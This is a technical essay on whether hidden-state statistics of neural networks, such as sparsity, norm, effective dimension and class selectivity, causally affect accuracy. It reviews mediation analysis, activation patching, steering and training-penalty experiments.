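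If the output matrix stays the same, the score falls to 1.5. If the same rotation also turns the token's row into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the score is again 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. Normalization doesn't affect this comparison because it divides both hidden states by the same number.

The same procedure works for a complete model with RMS normalization. Engineers first merge the weights $\gamma_i$ into the matrices that follow them. For a rotation *Q*, they then multiply every matrix that writes to the hidden state by *Q*, and every matrix *W* that reads from it by the reverse rotation $Q^\top$:

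$$(WQ^\top)\,\frac{Qh}{\text{RMS}(Qh)} = W\,\frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}.$$

The rotations cancel because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity and a rotation does not change a vector's RMS. The rotated model therefore gives the same outputs as the original, up to rounding error.

Two compression methods from 2024 rotate a model's hidden states for opposite purposes. SliceGPT concentrates their energy in a few coordinates and then deletes the coordinates with the least energy. QuaRot spreads out the energy of extreme coordinates so that four bits are enough to store each number. The deletion and the lower precision change the outputs somewhat, but the rotations alone make the hidden states sparser in SliceGPT and denser in QuaRot without changing which problems the model solves.

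A random rotation would remove nearly all differences in sparsity between problems. The coordinates of a randomly rotated vector roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 10 per cent of them carry about 44 per cent of the energy. In a model whose hidden states have 2,000 coordinates, nearly every hidden state would have a Top-10% energy within a few hundredths of 0.44, whether the problem was easy or hard. The correlation between sparsity and difficulty could largely disappear without any change in accuracy.

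The degree of coordinate sparsity alone therefore cannot explain a model's accuracy, which depends on how the hidden state lines up with the matrices that multiply it. Jin and colleagues infer from the concentration of energy in fewer dimensions that the model uses a more concentrated set of features. The argument also weakens this inference. A rotation changes the number of active coordinates but not the information in the hidden state, so the number of active coordinates is not a count of features.

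Sparsity could still matter within a model whose weights stay fixed, because the original axes are particular directions and some of them may have special roles. In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues examined, for example, the outlier dimensions favour frequent words. A researcher could restate the sparsity claim as "too much energy in these directions makes the model choose common words over the right answer". This claim would also hold for a rotated model, which would contain the same directions under different coordinates.

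The claim could also be about a quantity that doesn't depend on the axes, such as the eigenvalue-based effective rank of a set of hidden states. Both versions can be tested. But a correlation between Top-k energy and accuracy is only indirect evidence for either, because Top-k energy measures neither the energy in chosen directions nor the eigenvalues.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The claim that difficulty affects the statistic, which in turn affects accuracy, is a claim about mediation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the quantities in such a claim. Suppose each problem has an easy and a hard version, and someone can give either version the other's normal sparsity. The accuracies below are invented.

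| | Sparsity of the easy version | Sparsity of the hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 80% | 70% |
| Hard version | 60% | 40% |

- The total effect compares the two versions with their normal sparsity: 40 − 80 = −40 points.
- The natural direct effect makes the problem harder but keeps the sparsity at its easy-version value: 60 − 80 = −20 points.
- The natural indirect effect keeps the easy problem but gives it the sparsity of the hard version: 70 − 80 = −10 points.

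The chain requires a negative indirect effect. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect. Here they are −20 and −10 points, which add up to −30 instead of −40, because high sparsity does more harm on hard problems. Giving the hard version the easy version's sparsity raises accuracy by 20 points, so sparsity accounts for 10 or 20 of the 40 points lost, depending on the starting point. Pearl's general formula subtracts this reverse indirect effect from the direct effect, which gives the correct total of −20 − 20 = −40 points.

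He also defines a controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everyone. This effect is −20 points when sparsity is fixed at the easy version's level and −30 when it is fixed at the hard version's. A controlled effect has no indirect counterpart, because fixing the mediator blocks the path an indirect effect takes.

Separate evidence for each link may not establish an indirect effect. Suppose difficulty raises sparsity only in algebra problems, and sparsity lowers accuracy only in geometry problems. Both effects appear in the average over the two subjects, but the indirect effect of difficulty on accuracy through sparsity is zero because no problem has both links.

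In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is this change in the ratio, expressed as a proportional increase. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the "nurse" prompt but set that neuron to its value from the "man" prompt. To measure the direct effect, they used the "man" prompt but kept the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt.

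In medicine, researchers can rarely observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so they usually need extra assumptions to estimate these effects. A language model can process both prompts, which removes this obstacle. Vig and colleagues could also test many components, and they found that on one set of sentences, changing ten of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 model matched the indirect effect of changing all of them.

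A neuron's activation is a number that researchers can copy from one run to another. Top-k energy is also a number, but the model has no place to put it. Suppose an easy problem produces a hidden state with an energy of 0.64 and its hard version produces one with 0.80. The indirect effect requires the easy problem's hidden state to have an energy of 0.80, and many vectors meet that condition. The effect is undefined until someone supplies a rule *g* that turns the old hidden state and the new value into a specific vector:

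$$\text{NIE}_g = E\big[Y(x^*, g(h_{x^*}, S_x))\big] - E\big[Y(x^*, h_{x^*})\big],$$

where $x^*$ is the easy version, *x* is the hard version and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) states a similar requirement for the natural direct effect, which is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how to carry out the interventions in practice.

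In the toy model, setting the last two coordinates of (4, −2, 2, 1) to zero raises the energy to 0.80 and lowers the probability of the correct token by 0.31. A gentler rule raises the absolute value of every coordinate to the power 1.5, keeps the signs and rescales the vector to its old norm, which gives (4.44, −1.57, 1.57, 0.56). The energy rises almost as much, to 0.79, but the probability falls by only 0.04.

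Copying the whole hidden state from the hard version into the easy version transfers the right sparsity, but at the last layer it also transfers all the next-token probabilities. The indirect effect on the next token would therefore equal the total effect for any statistic, even the last digit of the hidden state's third coordinate.

### What a sound intervention must hold fixed

Experiments that scale or perturb activations can test the link from a statistic to accuracy, but their results are evidence about that particular statistic only if they hold several other things fixed:

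- **The problem and the model.** The prompt, the weights and the sampling settings should be identical with and without the intervention. If the model samples its answers, many attempts per problem are necessary to separate the effect from chance.
- **The place of the change.** The same statistic can have different effects at different layers, and changing it at one token is a different intervention from changing it at every token.
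- **Other statistics.** An intervention on sparsity should keep the norm constant, and an intervention on the norm should keep the direction constant.
- **The size of the disturbance.** A control intervention should move the hidden state equally far without changing the statistic.
- **Unrelated information.** As far as possible, probes for the topic or the requested answer format should give the same result before and after the change.

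Controlling for the size of the disturbance is particularly important because any large change to a hidden state can damage an answer. In the toy model, changing (4, −2, 2, 1) to (4, −2, 0, 0) moves the hidden state by 2.2 and lowers the probability of the right token from 0.60 to 0.29. Reversing the sign of the last coordinate instead moves the hidden state by 2.0 and leaves the energy at 0.64, but still lowers the probability to 0.40. Without this comparison, an experimenter might attribute the whole fall to 0.29 to sparsity.

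Variables that the statistic may affect, such as response length or confidence, should be allowed to change. At the last layer, holding the next-token probabilities fixed would rule out any effect on the next token.

The new values should also stay within the range that real prompts produce. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on conflicting information, a context that contradicted what the model had learned raised Top-10% energy in Qwen2.5-3B by about 0.05. An intervention that raises it by 0.40 could impair the model in ways unrelated to difficulty.

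Experimenters should raise and lower the statistic by realistic amounts, using several rules for constructing the new hidden state. If the rules give consistent results and the control has little effect, the experiment supports a causal role for the statistic. If one rule lowers accuracy and another raises it at the same sparsity, the experiment has measured the effects of particular changes to the hidden state, not a single effect of sparsity.

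## Experiments that changed activations or inputs

Several studies have changed a model's hidden states or its inputs. Some of these interventions had large effects on accuracy, but they usually changed much more than the activation statistic. Other studies tested only whether task difficulty affects the statistic, not whether the statistic affects accuracy.

### Shrinking high-norm hidden states

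*The Tell-Tale Norm* reports the largest effects and tests whether the statistic affects accuracy. Whenever a hidden state in the last quarter of the layers had an unusually high norm, the researchers multiplied the whole vector by 0.1. As a control, they shrank the same share of hidden states by the same factor at random tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | No change | 0.5% of states, high norm | 0.5% of states, random | 5% of states, high norm | 5% of states, random |
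|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 90.0 | 48.7 | 88.3 | 0.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 58.8 | 28.8 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88.3 | 87.7 | 88.1 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, GSM8K | 94.3 | 89.3 | 94.5 | 82.7 | 88.9 |

Shrinking high-norm states did more harm in every row, although the difference was small in the 8B Llama model. The appendix lists identical MMLU-Pro accuracies for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at three of the four high-norm settings. This is probably a copying error, but the rows above don't depend on those values.

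The intervention damaged more than reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that could no longer reason but still named a letter would score about 25 per cent. Qwen3-14B scored 11.4 per cent when 1 per cent of high-norm states were shrunk and zero when 5 per cent were. A published example shows how scores can fall this low. The task was to work out how much money three friends had shared. After the researchers shrank 91 high-norm tokens out of 2,048, the response broke down into fragments and never gave an answer. After they shrank 271 random tokens, the response was full of garbled words but still gave the correct answer, $120.

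The result could mean that the high norms themselves matter or that the tokens that have them matter for other reasons. In the late layers of Qwen3-8B, these tokens are often words such as "if", "so", "but" and "not", which affect how an argument proceeds. Norm has a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the model's output, so many of these tokens occur where several continuations are plausible. A disturbance there can easily change the rest of the response. By comparison, random tokens include many that leave the next token nearly certain, such as the first half of a long word.

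The two conditions also differ in how far they move each vector and how many tokens they affect. Shrinking a vector to a tenth of its length moves it by 360 if its norm is 400, but by only 90 if its norm is 100. However, the random control probably affected more tokens, because it chose them independently at each layer, whereas high norms tend to recur at the same tokens. At a rate of 5 per cent per layer, random selection affects about 40 per cent of all tokens at least once over the ten layers in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B.

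Norm has a causal role in this experiment, because later layers rotate a shorter vector more and can overwrite what earlier layers computed. But a tenfold cut in norm is far larger than the expected difference between a successful and a failed attempt, so the experiment does not show that such differences affect accuracy.

Three further controls would help separate the norm from the tokens:

| Control | Expected result if the norm matters | Expected result if only the tokens matter |
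|---|---|---|
| Turn the same high-norm states by a comparable angle but keep their norm | Less harm than shrinking | Similar harm |
| Shrink states of ordinary norm at the same words, with similar output entropy | Less harm than at high norm | Similar harm |
| Multiply high-norm states by 0.9 or 1.1 | Accuracy moves in opposite directions | No consistent difference between the two |

### Adding noise to image networks

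Yadav (2026) makes a stronger causal claim about a similar statistic in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. He added random noise to the second-to-last layer of three classifiers that sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. He then measured effective dimension, which is the participation ratio without dividing by the number of eigenvalues. The table shows the largest changes.

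| Network | Accuracy before | Change in effective dimension | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.8% | +219 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 85.9% | +217 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4% | +666 | −75.7 points |

Across 21 measurements from the three networks, the change in effective dimension correlated at −0.94 with the change in accuracy. Yadav concludes that the added dimensions caused the loss. However, the three rows of the table alone give a correlation of −1.00, because two of the data points nearly coincide and the third is far away. For every 100 added dimensions, the ResNets lost about 0.7 points of accuracy and DenseNet121 lost 11, so no single effect of dimension on accuracy fits all three networks.

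He attributes DenseNet121's collapse to its many skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers. But only the final classifier follows the second-to-last layer, so noise added there has no skip connections to spread through. A likelier reason is that the noise was larger relative to DenseNet121's activations. The layer's effective dimension rose by 666 out of 1,024 coordinates, which suggests that noise made up most of the variance.

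The experimenter controlled the noise, not the dimension. Noise raises the effective dimension and also corrupts the information that the classifier needs, so it is a common cause of both changes. In ResNet18, one can separate the two effects exactly. The classifier computes ten scores from a vector *z* of 512 coordinates:

$$\text{scores} = Wz + b,$$

where *W* has ten rows. At least 502 independent directions *n* therefore satisfy $Wn = 0$, and adding noise along them leaves every score unchanged:

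$$W(z + n) + b = Wz + b.$$

Such noise could raise the effective dimension by hundreds without changing any prediction, so a higher effective dimension at this layer is not enough to lower accuracy.

Yadav partly addressed the ambiguity by testing four kinds of noise on ResNet18. At increases of 42 to 46 dimensions, Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random values to extremes, lowered accuracy by 0.41 to 0.49 points. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, lowered it by 0.86. Because the first three results roughly agree, effective dimension is a fair summary of how much damage these kinds of noise do, but all of them spread over the useful directions as well as the unused ones.

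He also lowered the effective dimension by keeping only the main directions of variation. ResNet18's accuracy fell by 0.05 points with nine directions and by 3.02 points with eight. Keeping eight directions removed only 2.4 effective dimensions, yet it reduced accuracy twice as much as noise that added 219. The number of classes probably explains this. The average activations of ten classes can differ along at most nine directions, so keeping only eight may merge classes that the network needs to tell apart.

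Higher effective dimension does not always accompany higher accuracy, which is a further problem for a simple causal explanation. Among 52 pretrained image networks, those with a higher effective dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, with a partial correlation of 0.75 after controlling for size. In the noise experiment, a higher dimension was associated with lower accuracy. These results can both be true if the extra dimensions contain useful distinctions in the pretrained networks and noise in the experiment, but then the number of dimensions alone does not determine the effect on accuracy.

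### Changing the demand for reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura changed the task or the model's mode and measured the effect on StALT, their statistic for how far the hidden state moves between tokens. They used Qwen3-4B and mathematics problems with integer answers. StALT was higher in the version trained for reasoning than in the base model, and higher still when that version's thinking mode was on. Accuracy and response length also rose.

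These comparisons test whether the demand for reasoning affects the statistic. They cannot show that a higher StALT improves answers, because training and longer reasoning can improve answers in other ways.

In another experiment, Furuya and Tanimura put part or all of a worked solution into the prompt. As the model received more of the solution, accuracy rose and responses became shorter. Average StALT fell with half the solution but returned nearly to its original level with all of it. They attribute the return to the changing mix of responses. StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses, but more responses were now correct, and correct responses have higher StALT. They conclude that the supplied solution replaces some of the model's internal computation.

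The same pattern could appear just because some responses move from the incorrect group to the correct one. Suppose five responses have StALT values of 10, 9, 6, 4 and 2, and only the first two are correct. The averages are 9.5 for correct responses and 4 for incorrect ones. If help makes the third response correct without changing any values, the averages fall to 8.3 and 3, while the overall average stays at 6.2. The fall in the overall average when the model was given half a solution is better evidence, because regrouping cannot explain it.

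StALT and accuracy also moved in opposite directions when the researchers trained the model on solutions to the test problems. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. A high StALT is therefore not necessary for good accuracy, at least when the model has seen the solutions. It might still help a model that has to find a solution itself, but testing this would require directly changing the hidden-state movement on a fixed problem. Furuya and Tanimura acknowledge that their interventions do not isolate a single causal mechanism.

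### Steering along a difficulty direction

Gjølbye and colleagues did change hidden states directly. They trained a linear probe to predict problem difficulty and used its weights as a direction $\hat d$. While DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasoned about programming problems, they shifted its hidden state at every token:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat d,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the hidden states along that direction. A strength α of 1 therefore corresponds to one standard deviation of natural variation. Their controls used shifts of the same size along a random direction and along one perpendicular to the probe's. This matches the size of the disturbance, which the experiment on high-norm states did not.

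The outcome was the length-corrected correlation between difficulty and directness. The table shows three of the nine strengths they tested.

| Direction | α = −3 | α = 0 | α = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty probe | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Perpendicular to the probe | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Stronger shifts had no consistent effect along any direction, and reasoning length stayed within about 5 per cent. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real change of 0.1 in the correlation. At α = 0 nothing is added to the hidden state, so all three conditions are the same, yet their correlations range from 0.32 to 0.53.

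The correlation is also a poor outcome measure for this intervention. If a shift towards "harder" made the path more direct by the same amount on every problem, the ranking of problems would stay the same, and so would the correlation. Comparing average directness across intervention strengths would better test whether the direction affects path shape.

Two other tests removed the difficulty information from recorded hidden states and recalculated the correlation. In the reasoning model, removing the probe's direction changed the correlation by no more than 0.02 per cent. The researchers then removed three directions on programming problems. A linear probe could barely predict difficulty afterwards, but the correlation stayed at 0.483. Directness sums movement over 3,584 dimensions, so removing a few should have little effect. The tests show that the movement behind the correlation does not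 lie mainly in the removed directions. Because the responses were already complete, the tests could not measure what the model would have done without the difficulty information.

Gjølbye and colleagues write in their appendix that the tests are "jointly inconsistent with a causal role" for the difficulty direction. In the main text, they say only that the interventions did not identify the direction as a causal handle, which fits the evidence better. The steering results do not include accuracy, so they are evidence about whether represented difficulty affects path shape, but not about whether path shape affects how often the model answers correctly.

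A direction that works well for reading information, such as difficulty, from activations can work badly for changing it, because a probe can give a large weight to coordinates that only provide context. Steering along the probe's direction changes these coordinates too, although difficulty does not affect them.

Bulut cites the error-prediction study by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that correctness signals are hard to use in causal interventions. Failed interventions show that a good predictor of correctness may not be a way to control it, but they do not prove that the model makes no use of the information. Lugoloobi and Russell, for example, raised accuracy by shifting hidden states along a difficulty direction.

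### Steering towards better reasoning

Some interventions on hidden states change reasoning in useful ways. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Lihao Sun and colleagues (2026) followed hidden states from one reasoning step to the next. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, Sun's team found that correct and incorrect solutions diverge at late steps and that steering based on these trajectories can redirect the reasoning. This is evidence that the hidden state's position and movement affect what the model does next.

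Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*. They first found a direction that separates long, redundant reasoning from concise reasoning. Pushing hidden states along it shortened responses, but stronger pushes stopped helping and eventually did harm. They attributed this to noise in the direction and projected it onto the few dimensions in which the model's activations mostly vary:

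$$v_{\text{projected}} = UU^\top v,$$

where *v* is the original direction and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span those dimensions. With the projected direction, they cut the number of generated tokens by up to 71 per cent while accuracy stayed the same or improved on several mathematics benchmarks.

The projection keeps the intervention closer to states that real prompts produce, so the result is more convincing than one obtained by shrinking vectors tenfold. Both studies support a causal role for particular hidden states and directions. They give less support to causal claims about a norm, a sparsity score or directness, because two steering vectors can change such a measure by the same amount and have opposite effects on the answer.

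### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the model's computation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and save its activations.
2. Run it on a similar prompt that leads to a different answer.
3. Repeat the second run with one saved activation in place of the original, and measure how far the output moves towards the first answer.

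Researchers often measure the output as the difference between the scores of the two answers. If this difference is 3 on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 2 after patching, the patch has restored (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of the effect. The inserted activation comes from a real prompt, so it is more likely to be natural than one filled with noise or zeros.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* that restoring a component in a failed run and damaging it in a successful run test different things. If an answer requires two components together, restoring one may do nothing, while damaging one breaks the answer. If either component is enough, the results reverse. Other components can also compensate for a damaged one, which hides its normal role. The experiment on high-norm states damaged only successful runs, so even with better controls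 it could not show that a high norm is enough to produce a correct answer.

Patching only part of a hidden state creates another risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 on easy problems and −1 on hard ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. An experimenter patches the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from an easy problem into a hard one:

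$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{hard}} + vv^\top(h_{\text{easy}} - h_{\text{hard}}) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The patch has activated a pathway that plays no part on real prompts, but the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent difficulty. Patching the whole hidden state would give (1, 0) and have no effect, so comparing the two patches can expose the problem.

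Makelov and colleagues found such cases in a small GPT-2 model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitively good explanations. The disagreement is about how to interpret a successful patch, so the comparison with a whole-state patch is still needed.

Patching could test the effect of norms directly. If the recipient's hidden state is (3, 4) and the donor's is (0, 10), their norms are 5 and 10. An experimenter can transfer only the norm, which gives (6, 8), or only the direction, which gives (0, 5). Experimenters could do this between successful and failed attempts at the same problem, in a layer before the last, to measure how much of the difference each part accounts for. Sparsity is harder to isolate because many different changes to the coordinates produce the same sparsity score.

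### Accuracy gains from methods that use a statistic

A method that uses a statistic can raise accuracy even if the statistic has no effect on accuracy. *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports an average relative gain of 4.51 per cent from three such methods, which would raise an accuracy of 70.0 per cent to 73.2 per cent. One method applies a layer again when the norm peaks there. Another stores high-norm states and adds to a later state the stored one most similar to it. The third uses norms to choose among finished responses. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B in per cent. NQ-Open consists of factual questions.

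| Method | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 60.0 | 95.4 | 67.9 | 28.8 |
| Repeating layers at norm peaks | 70.0 | 95.5 | 71.7 | 25.2 |
| Adding stored high-norm states | 66.7 | 96.7 | 71.2 | 25.2 |
| Selecting responses by norm | 66.7 | 96.2 | 71.4 | 26.8 |

The first two methods intervene on the hidden states, but neither changes only the norm. Repeating a layer adds computation and changes the vector's direction. Adding a stored state brings in information from earlier in the response. The gains could come from these changes, with the norm used only to choose where to make them.

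There is some evidence that the norm is useful for guiding steering. On AIME 2024, norm-guided steering scored 66.7 per cent, while steering guided by output entropy or by token probability scored 56.7 per cent. Steering guided by sparse-autoencoder features came close to the norm-guided version, at 65.0 per cent. For layer repetition, the most informative control would apply the same number of extra passes at random tokens. If that control also reached 70 per cent, the extra computation would explain the gain.

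Higher norms do not consistently improve answers. The norm grows as the model repeats a layer, but with eight repetitions accuracy fell to 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 67.9 per cent on GSM8K. All three methods also lowered accuracy on NQ-Open. The researchers suggest that the model overanalyses questions that require only recall. If so, the effect of more intense computation depends on the task.

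Steering the model by adding stored high-norm states raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 66.7 per cent, but selecting among the steered responses by norm lowered it to 60.0 per cent. The combination did worse than steering alone on all seven reasoning benchmarks, in both Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers suggest that steering changes the distribution of norms on which the selection relies. A norm that predicts correctness in unsteered responses can therefore stop predicting it once the hidden states are changed.

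Using sparsity to choose worked examples for the prompt produced a much smaller gain. Jin and colleagues reached 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 75.2 per cent for a baseline, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

A net gain of seven answers could be chance, depending on how often the two methods disagreed. If the new method solved seven problems that the baseline missed and lost none, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.016. If it gained 27 and lost 20, the p-value is about 0.4. A net gain of seven is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the methods disagreed on at most nine problems. Two prompts with different worked examples would probably produce more than nine disagreements.

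Even a large, reliable gain would mainly support the prediction claim, because sparsity could help by identifying examples of suitable difficulty, whose content then improves the answer. Researchers could test whether sparsity adds anything beyond difficulty by comparing these examples with ones chosen by human difficulty ratings, keeping topics and prompt lengths the same. To test whether sparsity itself affects the answer, they would have to keep the examples fixed and change the hidden states.

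## Evidence from training

Researchers can also change a statistic during training by adding a reward or penalty for it to the training objective. If networks with very different values of the statistic are equally accurate, accuracy does not depend on a particular value. If accuracy rises and falls with the statistic, it is more plausible that the statistic affects accuracy. The clearest example comes from image classification, where the statistic was class selectivity.

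### Class selectivity in image networks

A unit in an image network is selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of images than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with the index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

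Selective units are easy to interpret, and many studies had used them to explain how networks work. Morcos and colleagues tested how important these units are by setting one unit at a time to zero and recording how much the network's test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

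Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that removing units from a finished network has two weaknesses. Other units may hold copies of the same information, which hides the importance of the one removed. The test also cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore put selectivity into the loss that training minimizes:

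$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. The second term contains the average selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ of all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting.

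| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | Not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

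The gain in the first row came at α = −1, which lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25 per cent at α = 5.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a selective response over several units, so that no single unit looks selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted combination of units. The selectivity of this combination also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just spread their selectivity across units. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, perhaps because layers so close to the output have to separate the classes.

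These experiments are strong evidence that image networks do not need highly selective units. One accurate network without such units is enough to show this, whatever else the penalty changed. The evidence that selectivity reduces accuracy is weaker, because accuracy did not rise steadily as selectivity fell. In ResNet18, accuracy peaked at a selectivity of 0.22 and had fallen back to near its original level at 0.12.

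### What else a penalty changes

A training penalty affects every weight in the network, so it is an even more fat-handed intervention than editing a hidden state. It also competes with the task loss. At α = 5, raising average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.75 would lower the total loss by 2.0. Lowering cross-entropy by the same amount would require making the probability of the correct class 7.4 times as high on every image. Training will therefore increase selectivity even when accuracy falls sharply, and a strong reward for an irrelevant property could reduce accuracy similarly.

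Competition between the penalty and the task cannot explain why accuracy rose at α = −1. But many penalties reduce overfitting, and this one may have done so for reasons that have little to do with selectivity. A useful control would penalize an unrelated statistic at a strength that constrains the network about as much.

Penalizing a statistic during training can leave accuracy unchanged even if the statistic matters. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. The extra term can make the loss so hard to minimize that the statistic never reaches the intended value. Ordinary training may also push the statistic in the same direction, so that an explicit penalty adds little.

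A training experiment on Top-k energy in a language model would need to check whether the model had evaded the penalty. Rotating the hidden states and weights together can leave every answer unchanged, so training could satisfy a penalty on coordinate sparsity without reducing accuracy. Image networks allow less of this rotation because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. If a language model's accuracy stayed the same under such a penalty, the model would not need coordinate sparsity to perform as well, but the energy in particular directions might still matter.

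### Generalization measures in thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues compared many trained networks instead of penalizing a statistic. They wanted to explain the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on training data. They tested more than 40 proposed measures, including the size of the weights and sharpness, which describes how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

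The main experiment varied seven training choices, including learning rate, depth and dropout, with three options for each. This gave 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and repetitions brought the total to more than 10,000. Each network was trained until its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ calculated over all networks has the same flaw as a correlation between activation statistics and accuracy over problems of mixed difficulty. For example, a measure that reflects only a network's depth would reach a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in a single training choice, and averaged the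 results. The depth-only measure then scored 0.11.

This still leaves a common cause in place, because the one training choice that differs may affect both the measure and the gap. The study's second test tried to address this. For each pair of networks, *V<sub>μ</sub>* records which has the higher value of the measure μ and *V<sub>g</sub>* which has the larger gap. The score is

$$K(\mu) = \min_{|S| \le 2} \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)},$$

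where *S* is a set of up to two training choices. The numerator is the information that the measure gives about the gap once the choices in *S* are known, and the denominator is the uncertainty about the gap that remains without the measure. A score of zero means that some set *S* accounts for the whole relation, so the measure probably has no direct link to the gap.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ with one choice varied | Score *K* |
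|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Spectral measure | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |

The path norm combines the squared weights along every path from input to output. The spectral measure is based on how strongly each layer can stretch a vector. In theory, a higher spectral measure should accompany a larger gap, but in these networks it accompanied a smaller one. The spectral measure still has the second-highest *K* in the table, because *K* does not depend on the direction of a relation.

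*K* is also a weak test of causation. It holds only two training choices fixed, so the other five can still be common causes of the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven would not help, because the formula would then leave no uncertainty about the gap for a measure to reduce. The method assumes that training choices affect the gap only through some measure, which rules out the direct effects that a causal test should detect. Jiang and colleagues call their approach a small step towards finding causal relationships.

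### Failures that averages hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) evaluates each measure by its worst result, because an average can hide a consistent failure. If a measure always predicts the right direction in nine kinds of comparison and always the wrong one in a tenth, its average error is only 10 per cent, but a theory built on it would be wrong about the tenth kind every time.

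They trained about 10,000 networks with different learning rates, depths, widths, training-set sizes and datasets, and tested 24 measures. Each comparison changed one setting between two specific values, such as depth from two blocks to three, and kept the others fixed. They used ten random seeds per setting and discarded comparisons in which the change in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise. For width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained.

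Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for all seeds. Success in every comparison is a demanding standard that a useful measure can fail, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the failures as a way to find out where each measure applies. Most measures predicted the effects of changes in training-set size well. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the path norm predicted the effect of every change in depth, but it failed on some of these changes when the data included CIFAR-10.

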